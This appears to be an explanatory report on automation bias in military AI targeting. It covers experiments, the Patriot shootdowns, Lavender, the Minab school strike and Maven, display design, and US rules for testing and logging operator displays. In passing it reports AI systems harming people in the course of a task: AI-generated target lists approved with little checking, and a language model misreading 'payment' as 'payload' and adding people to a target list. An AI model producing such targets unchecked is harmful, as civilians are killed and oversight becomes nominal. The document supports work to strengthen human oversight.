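Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators still got some evidence from the wreckage. Meduza reports that the drone's computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could read the terrain images it used to navigate and examine code that they say showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. This evidence doesn't show what was in the camera's view in the last seconds. A recorder built to survive the explosion could show that if investigators reached it, but in Zaporizhzhia the side under attack collected the wreckage.

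## Why operators approve machine recommendations without checking

An operator with a working link and plenty of time can still let a bad action through by approving it without checking. The way the work is arranged pushes even conscientious operators towards this automation bias, though it can look like laziness.

### How the habit forms

On another night in the harbour, the controller requests approval to block Contact 31, which it has labelled suspicious. The operator sees the label first, then a camera image showing a dark shape on the foredeck. An operator who saw the image first might recognise a net drum, but one who has just read "suspicious" is more likely to see a gun mount.

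Checking also takes time. If a check takes 45 seconds and the controller is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator spends 15 minutes checking for every error found, even if the checks never miss one. At 99.5 per cent, that rises to two and a half hours. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

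Skipping the check usually has no bad consequences. If the controller is right 95 per cent of the time, an operator who approves ten labels without checking them has about a 60 per cent chance of approving no wrong ones. When a label is wrong, the operator may never find out.

Operators also have to justify disagreeing with the software. On many displays, they can approve a recommendation with one press but must give a reason to reject it. If a contact they rejected turns out to be an attacker, they have to explain why they overruled the software, whereas an operator who approved a wrong label can cite what the display showed.

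That pressure may weaken when the request is to fire. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction. An operator may therefore hesitate over a request to fire but readily accept a label that marks a contact as harmless.

### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by approving the block on a fishing boat. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine didn't report it. If the controller labels an attack boat harmless and raises no alert, the operator has nothing to approve or reject, so the mistake won't appear in a log of approvals.

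In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

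A rule requiring human approval deals only with errors of commission. To catch errors of omission, somebody has to look at contacts the software has not flagged.

### What experiments with military tasks have found

In the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later did. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft. They could usually change each answer after receiving advice described as coming from an AI program or a human analyst. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

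Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. Random advice would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points.

People with a little exposure to AI were the most likely to switch in response to AI advice. The estimated chance of switching was 19 per cent for those least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with middling familiarity and 22 per cent for the most familiar. For factual knowledge of AI, the chance was 22 per cent among those who knew least, peaked at 25 per cent and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. The last figure is based on only 25 participants, who answered both knowledge questions correctly.

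Switching can be reasonable. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so it made sense to defer to an adviser described as well tested. The design made everyone commit to an answer before seeing the advice, so it can't show what happens when the machine's answer comes first, as it does on most displays. It also can't measure omissions, a limit that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in the cadet study.

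The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and serving personnel may even be too suspicious of software. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made strike decisions using a replica of a real targeting system. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion (the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good), especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and complains that people often claim automation bias in targeting without evidence.

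The finding is a useful correction, but it concerns who supplied the information, not whether officers checked it. An officer who approves 80 per cent of colleagues' suggestions and 70 per cent of the software's is averse to the software, but may be checking neither. A reader commenting on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support* raised the further doubt that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

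The Australian Army Research Centre also reports that participants in a pilot study with realistic simulations may have given the AI's data no weight. Taken together, the military studies don't support the idea that soldiers automatically obey machines. But the sessions were short, and in none of the studies did participants spend weeks approving recommendations that were nearly always right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

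During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft. On the night of 22–23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. On 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units habitually used the automatic settings.

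In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria for one. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile symbol coming straight at them. It did not show that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and that nobody had narrowed them to the ones Iraq had.

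The battery also sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. This seemed to the crew to confirm the missile symbol, but investigators thought the Tornado's transponder had probably failed.

The crew fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide and little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not prepared them to spot false alarms.

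In the F/A-18 case, which involved a different control arrangement, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire yet, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. This was a mode error, like the one with Boat 3.

A January 2005 report summary from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to deliberate. But in the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a tiny misclassification rate was likely to make a friendly aircraft appear as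 a threat on an operator's screen.

Automation bias only partly explains these deaths. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong classification, but their superiors had trained them to trust the system and had deployed them without equipment that might have revealed the error.

### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the best-known figures from such reports, repeated in *Black Box Warfare*, Lavender identified more than 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war, and operators approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *+972* also reported that a check of a sample had found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and that officers often confirmed only that the target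 was a man.

If those figures are right, 37,000 checks of 20 seconds each would have taken about 206 hours in total, and about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. Confirming that a target was male could catch only the women among them, so a man wrongly labelled a militant would pass however carefully the officer looked.

The Israeli army disputed the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing *Washington Post* reporting from December 2024, conclude that the early accounts of approval within seconds were probably wrong. They interpret Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

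If commanders decided that a certain Lavender score was enough to approve a target, an officer who approved a name quickly was following policy, and no redesign of the display would have helped. If the rules demanded a real check and officers skipped it, automation bias is a better explanation. The number of wrong targets could be the same in both cases. Outsiders can't tell which case applies. Qalyoen (2026) notes in *The Influence of AI Systems on Military Decision-Making* that Lavender's design and training data are not public, and neither is any log of how long officers spent on each name or how many they rejected.

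### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number at 165 or more and identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians, though it had said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guards base.

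Most accounts agree that the school stood on land that had once been part of the base, and that American intelligence had failed to record the change. The change was easy to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, and according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, even Iranian business listings showed the school.

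AI's role in the Minab school strike is disputed. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), on the German international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, says US officials confirmed that AI helped analysts process intelligence and identify potential targets during the operation, but this does not establish that AI picked this target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also quotes officials who thought new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources also blamed people, saying that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the base was a fixed site it already knew about.

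According to Military Times, those sources pointed to outdated data, maintained by people, that went into Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform. By that account, the error was already in the data when Maven processed it. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety specialist, told Democracy Now! that the Pentagon had confirmed using the language model Claude through Maven, but that its role in the strike was unclear. Asia Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the defence secretary whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified it.

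The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a CNN report in which three sources described repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. They said that senior officers had bypassed these warnings and that this contributed directly to the strike. If so, the failure looks more like a decision to skip a known check than an operator trusting a display too readily. AI could still have contributed if faster software created pressure to skip the check, but no public evidence settles that. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the Pentagon had released no findings from its investigation five months later.

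The strike was part of the background to a hearing on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses said human approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university, none of whom spoke for the Pentagon. Their warning fits the experiments on automation bias, but it is expert opinion about approval in general and does not establish what happened in Minab.

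### Making people look before they approve

The harbour display could show evidence before its recommendation, with Contact 31's radar track and camera picture on screen for ten seconds before the label "suspicious" appears. The label then can't influence the operator's first look, but the operator can wait out the ten seconds without looking. The evidence also has to be current, because an old map of Minab would have shown a military base even if it had appeared before any recommendation.

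A stricter design makes the operator enter a label before the controller's label appears. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to verify outputs independently. In their own experiment, cadets answered before seeing the machine's advice and rarely switched to wrong answers. But no group saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much the order helped. People who answer first may also stick with their answer when the machine is right.

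The extra step also takes time. On the regatta night, the operator answered 60 requests an hour at 45 seconds each and was busy 75 per cent of the time. Another 15 seconds per request would have left no spare time. A navy could reserve the step for requests to block or fire, where a wrong approval does the most harm.

Instructors can insert wrong labels into recorded contacts and show trainees afterwards which ones they accepted. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained some people on a simulated process-control aid that occasionally failed. These people later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the researchers warned that such training might not remove the risk completely. The training needs repeating, since an operator who then sees hundreds of correct labels in a row may lose the habit of checking.

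Trainees also need enough errors to practise on. At the controller's normal error rate, a trainee would see about two wrong labels in 40 recorded contacts. Raising the rate to 20 per cent would give the trainee eight to catch. Instructors should then tell trainees the true rate, because otherwise trainees may go on watch expecting the controller to be wrong one time in five.

If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of wrong recommendations and judge independently, both will miss the same error 16 per cent of the time. If the second simply follows the first, they will still miss 40 per cent. The evidence suggests that people tend to follow. The Modern War Institute describes research in which flight crews given wrong automated cues made the resulting error more often than crews using a paper checklist, and talked less with one another before deciding. A second reviewer should therefore answer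 before seeing either the first reviewer's decision or the machine's.

A bill introduced in the House in July 2026 would make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would help with mistakes like one Khlaaf described, in which a language model confused the Arabic for "payment" with "payload" and put people on a target list before somebody caught the error. In Minab, however, an officer could have met the requirement by consulting the outdated records that people maintained. The second source has to be recent and independent of the first.

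Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a minimum decision window of five seconds. This would stop reflexive button presses, but it is a quarter of the 20 seconds that alarmed critics in the reports on Lavender, and the harbour operator needs about 14 seconds just to read and decide on a pursuit. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposes keeping speed and scale within what users can mentally handle, which addresses the problem more directly but is harder to enforce.

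A commander could apply that principle by measuring how long a proper check takes. If it takes three minutes, one person can check at most 20 targets an hour, so checking 180 proposals an hour takes at least nine people. With fewer, the software has to be slowed down. Armies are instead using fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. Some of the staff no longer needed may have done routine work that software does well, but others may have been the people who would have noticed, for example, a playground in the target area.

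A time limit also can't help when a missile is a minute away. The checking then has to happen beforehand. For example, someone should have checked Patriot's generic missile criteria before its use in Iraq, but no one adapted them.

### Compared with what?

People misidentify targets without any AI. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) writes that software that compared the sensors and pointed out contradictions might have changed the result. He still wants a person to make the final decision in ground combat because he believes machines can't supply the judgement it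 requires.

Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as accepting it without checking. Kahn and colleagues cite the shooting down of the Iranian airliner in 1988, arguing that the *Vincennes*' combat system identified the aircraft correctly and that the crew overrode it under stress. Puscas blames the crew's overconfidence in the same system. These two careful accounts draw opposite lessons from one disaster, which is a good reason to be wary of arguing from individual cases, including Minab.

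Researchers could learn more from an experiment using recorded contacts whose identity they know, with threats and software errors kept as rare as they are in service. They would randomly assign experienced operators to work without the software, to see its answer before giving their own, or to give their own answer first. They would also score the software by itself. They would need to count wrong approvals, wrong rejections and threats the software never flagged separately, and run sessions long enough for operators to get used to the software being right.

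Even that would measure only the error rate for each decision, and software also changes how many decisions people make. With invented figures:

| | Targets approved in a day | Share wrong | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| People with software | 500 | 4% | 20 |

The software more than halves the error rate and quadruples the number of wrong targets. It would be safer if people working alone would have gone on to approve the same 500 targets over ten days, because they would have made 50 mistakes. But if they would have stopped at 50 targets because the war ended or the remaining targets weren't worth the effort, the software would be more dangerous. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires records from real operations that show how each target got onto the list, who checked it and what investigators later found there.

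## What rules require of operator displays, and how displays are tested

The main American rule on operator displays fills only a few lines of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The wording changed slightly between the first version, in 2012, and its replacement, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

| Requirement | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
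| Clarity | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | The same, for example by showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Status | "Traceable" feedback | "Transparent" feedback |
| Control | Clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | The same |

The example added to the first requirement is the most useful part for a designer. In the harbour, the authority table does this job.

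The change from "traceable" to "transparent" is harder to interpret. Someone can follow traceable feedback to its source, such as the 50-second-old radar reading behind an intruder's position, while transparent feedback only has to be clear to the person looking at it. The 2023 text makes up for some of this loss elsewhere by requiring that "relevant personnel" be able to see into, audit and explain the technology and its data. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) links this addition to the spread of neural networks since 2012. But "relevant personnel" could be engineers with a week to read the logs, so the clause doesn't require anyone to give the operator an explanation at 02:40.

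Neither version requires a confidence figure, sets a format for one or gives a minimum time for review. The closest either comes to a time limit is the 2023 definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Suppose the navy let the harbour boats fire unless the operator objected within 20 seconds, and two boats prepared to fire at once. Under the time budget used earlier for pursuits, the operator's stop order would reach the first boat after 17 seconds and the second after 31, which is too late. The weapon would then arguably no longer meet the definition, even though its stop button still worked.

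### Who checks the display

The interface clauses apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials check whether the weapon meets the interface clauses and whether tests have shown that the display and training allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

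The harbour boats would probably not need either review. Their operator chooses the target and approves each burst, which makes the gun semi-autonomous under the directive. Even if the boats could fire without approval, the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 version, points out that this exemption is new and, unlike the one for crewed ships and bases, is not limited to sudden or mass attacks. The navy would still have to meet the interface clauses, but its compliance would be judged in the ordinary buying process.

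The directive doesn't cover unarmed boats or software that isn't part of a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the policy would treat AI agents that plan operations and propose actions to commanders. It is also unclear how the policy would treat targeting platforms such as Maven, whose role in the Minab strike is still disputed.

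Two other details of the directive affect testing. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre calls the newer wording softer. The 2023 definition of a failure also includes "faulty human-machine interaction", so a test that measures only whether the gun hits what the operator selected would miss that kind of failure.

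### The order to revise the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. During those 90 days, Just Security described the update as still pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since published a revision, so anyone buying a system should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 wording.

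The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". It doesn't mention displays or set a time limit for corrective action. The definition suits a pursuit, which the operator can call off late, but for the gun "controllable" has to mean that the operator can act before it fires, and others would have to specify that requirement.

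They may do so in a different document. The memorandum also ordered the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI. If those methods include tests with operators, they could affect operator displays more than a new directive would.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text doesn't support this, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention, and sets out how officials may approve one. A designer who relied on the official's statement might leave out the countdown and stop control that an on-the-loop operator needs.

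### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has considered putting some of this into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June that goes further than the directive. For the harbour boats, its main requirements might translate like this:

| The Senate draft requires | The harbour would need |
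|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | An operator at the desk with time to look |
| A way to intervene or terminate | Pause and abort orders that the boats confirm |
| Fail-safe manual control | A route to the motors that bypasses the controller |
| Adequate monitoring data | Data age, link health and each boat's next action |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | A log that lets engineers reproduce the label |

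The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses matters for displays because when an operator notices a wrong label just in time, there are no casualties to investigate.

"Adequate" is no easier to test than "transparent", and NOTUS notes that the draft doesn't say what human judgment would involve. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments, worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he wrote the directive to adapt to new technology, and that Congress could still make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

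The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but left the details to the department. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's clauses, so the table shows what the Senate committee wanted in June and does not indicate what the law will require.

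Any such law would also need people to enforce it. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing routes.

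### What the auditors found

In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its chief AI office sets the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry it out. GAO found that the chief AI office had trouble coordinating this work and lacked staff. It recommended that the office define roles in the forum where officials settle such issues, set how often the forum meets, and deal with the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider directing the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

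According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after it entered service. The division that helps staff apply the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

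Ten projects are too few to represent 378, some were at an early stage, and GAO did not test any displays. The answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because a confidence figure that becomes inaccurate in service will go unnoticed unless someone keeps checking it against outcomes.

### Britain, NATO and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires that the relevant people understand a system and its outputs, and that designers build in ways to make this possible. NATO's 2021 principles call for AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent". Like the American directive, both state a general aim but set no score that a display must reach.

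The UN talks concern which weapons states may use at all. Just Security reports that governments have met since 2016 in an expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The UN had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but the group was still discussing draft text in 2025, partly because states disagree on how to define these weapons.

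In a 2018 paper for the talks, China listed the features of the weapons it thought a ban should cover, including no human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with a working stop button would fall outside China's definition, even if the operator had only two seconds to press it. The American and Chinese positions are closer on nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

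The United States told the UN in 2016 that "appropriate levels of human judgment" was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and where it operates. That justifies leaving "14 seconds" out of a directive that covers both missile defence and patrol boats, but not out of the contract for a particular boat. The 2023 directive requires a senior official to oversee the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for everything in these systems except the AI, and to work with the chief AI office on similar requirements for the AI.

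### Setting up a realistic test

When Boat 6 loses its link, the display may fail to mark the boat as out of contact, or the operator may fail to notice the mark. Engineers can test the display without operators by cutting the link a thousand times in simulation and measuring how soon the mark appears, but the navy needs operators to test whether they notice it.

Test participants should be the people who will stand the watch, with the training they will normally get. The engineers who built the display already know where to look, and a hand-picked crew of enthusiasts may do better than operators across the fleet. The group should include recently qualified operators and, if the navy lets them serve, colour-blind ones. Some should take the test at three in the morning, after several uneventful hours.

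The clock has to keep running while they think, which it didn't in the RoboLeader experiments. The radio link should have its usual delays, the telephone should ring, and the other five boats should keep sending requests. Testers then plant faults that a good display would help the operator catch:

| Planted fault | What the operator should do |
|---|---|
| Boat 6's link fails and its symbol stops moving | Stop counting on it to cover the south entrance |
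| A false radar reading gives a contact a speed of 45 knots | Reject the label "suspicious" |
| Boat 3 misses a change to its authority | Expect it to pursue without consent |
| Boat 4 acknowledges an abort but doesn't turn | Warn the other vessel by radio |

If testers plant too many faults, operators start looking for them. At the regatta's rate of 60 requests an hour, if testers made 5 per cent of requests wrong, each operator would see 12 wrong requests in a four-hour watch. Ten operators would together see 120 wrong requests and 2,280 right ones, and none would see errors more often than the controller normally makes them.

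Suppose ten operators use the old display and reject 48 of the 120 wrong requests, while ten others use a new one and reject 78. Suppose also that the share of right requests that operators reject rises from 2 to 6 per cent, or from about 46 requests to 137. The new display then catches 30 more errors but also leads to about 91 more mistaken refusals. The navy might accept this for requests to fire but not for requests to follow a contact, so it needs both counts for each type of request.

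Testers can measure understanding by pausing the simulation, blanking the screen and asking questions. "What is Boat 4 doing?" is a weak question if the answer was printed on the screen, a problem in the robot-carrier study by Boyce and colleagues. "Which entrance will have no boat in two minutes?" is better because the operator has to combine several facts. Pauses also let operators rest and hint at what the testers care about, so the navy should measure reaction times in separate sessions without pauses.

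### A pass-or-fail test for the harbour boats

No display can clearly fail a requirement for "transparent feedback on system status". For a lost link, the navy could replace it with this:

*When a boat loses its link, at least 90 per cent of trained operators report the right boat within 30 seconds and then state correctly what it will do next.*

Each operator works a simulated watch with regatta traffic. At a moment they can't predict, usually more than two hours in, the software cuts Boat 6's link. Operators report a lost boat by pressing its symbol. After 30 seconds, an instructor playing the commander telephones and asks what the boat will do. The right answer is that it will turn for home after five minutes without a link. Reporting a boat whose link is good counts as a failure, because otherwise an operator could be sure of including the lost boat by reporting them all.

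Each operator takes the test only once, because anyone who has seen the link fail will watch for it the next time. The navy must decide how many operators to test and how many failures to allow. A display that only 90 per cent of operators can use properly might still pass if the group tested happens to be good. If 29 operators take the test, the chance that all of them succeed with such a display is 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5 per cent. If the navy tests 61 operators and allows up to two failures, the risk of passing such a display is about the same.

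| Share of all operators who would succeed | Chance of passing: 29 tested, no failures allowed | Chance of passing: 61 tested, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 23% | 41% |
| 98% | 56% | 88% |

Both tests protect the navy equally well against a poor display, but the smaller one is much more likely to reject a good display. A display that works for 98 per cent of operators would fail it nearly half the time. A manufacturer would have good reason to pay for the larger test. A small navy might have to borrow operators from an ally to run it.

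The 90 per cent figure rests on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. One operator in ten could still rely on a boat that has left, which may be tolerable for a patrol. For the gun, the navy might want 99 per cent, but showing that with the same certainty would take 299 operators with no failures, a test few navies could arrange. A gun that locks itself when the link fails is more practical. Engineers can test the lock thousands of times, and safety doesn't depend on the operator noticing the failure.

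### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Investigators may need to know months later why an operator approved an action. For the request to block Contact 17, part of the log might read:

| Time | Event | Stored with it |
|---|---|---|
| 02:42:20 | Controller requests approval to block | The screen as the operator saw it, the sensor data, the score and the software version |
| 02:42:31 | Operator opens the radar track | How long it stayed open |
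| 02:42:40 | Operator approves | Who approved, and the authority table in force |
| 02:42:41 | Boat 4 acknowledges | The boat's own copy of the order |

The log has to record what the screen showed because the system may have held information that it didn't display. If the controller's data marked a radar position as 50 seconds old but the map showed it as current, a log of that data alone would make the operator look careless.

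The Senate draft uses the phrase "data and logic," but the reason a controller displays is a record of its logic only if the explanation is faithful. It's safer to keep the original sensor data and the exact software so that engineers can rerun the decision and test the stated reason. If the software uses random numbers, the log must keep those too, or the second run may give a different answer.

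A navy can test the log as well as the display. After a simulated watch, it gives the log to an officer who wasn't there and asks what the operator could see, what other choices the screen offered and whether the approval arrived before the deadline. The log passes if the officer's answers match the recording of the session and engineers get the same score on a second run.

Even a complete log can't show what the operator thought. If a check takes 45 seconds, an approval after two seconds shows that the operator didn't complete it, but a approval after 45 seconds doesn't prove that they did, since they may have been on the telephone. Reviewers should also examine approvals as often as rejections, because questioning only rejections gives operators another reason to approve.

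### Testing again after a change

The 2023 directive requires new tests when a system changes after its first operational trials, including tests of any new "operating state". For example, the harbour's temporary rule for the fishing fleet required consent for new pursuits while Boat 2 continued an older pursuit that didn't need it. An operator trained only on the usual table might misread that combination.

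A software update can also make a display misleading without changing its symbols. If engineers retrain the classifier, it might stop mistaking net drums for gun mounts but start having trouble with canopies. The total error rate falls, but operators who learned to doubt one kind of label now doubt the wrong one. Engineers could run the old and new versions overnight on 5,000 recorded contacts and find those whose labels changed. If 140 did, instructors could use those contacts to show operators where the controller has improved or got worse, then measure whether the operators reject the new errors.

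For weapons that need senior approval, the directive requires a new review when the algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. It does not define how large a difference is substantial. The navy should therefore decide before the first update how many labels must change before operators have to return to the simulator, because afterwards there will be pressure to call every change small.
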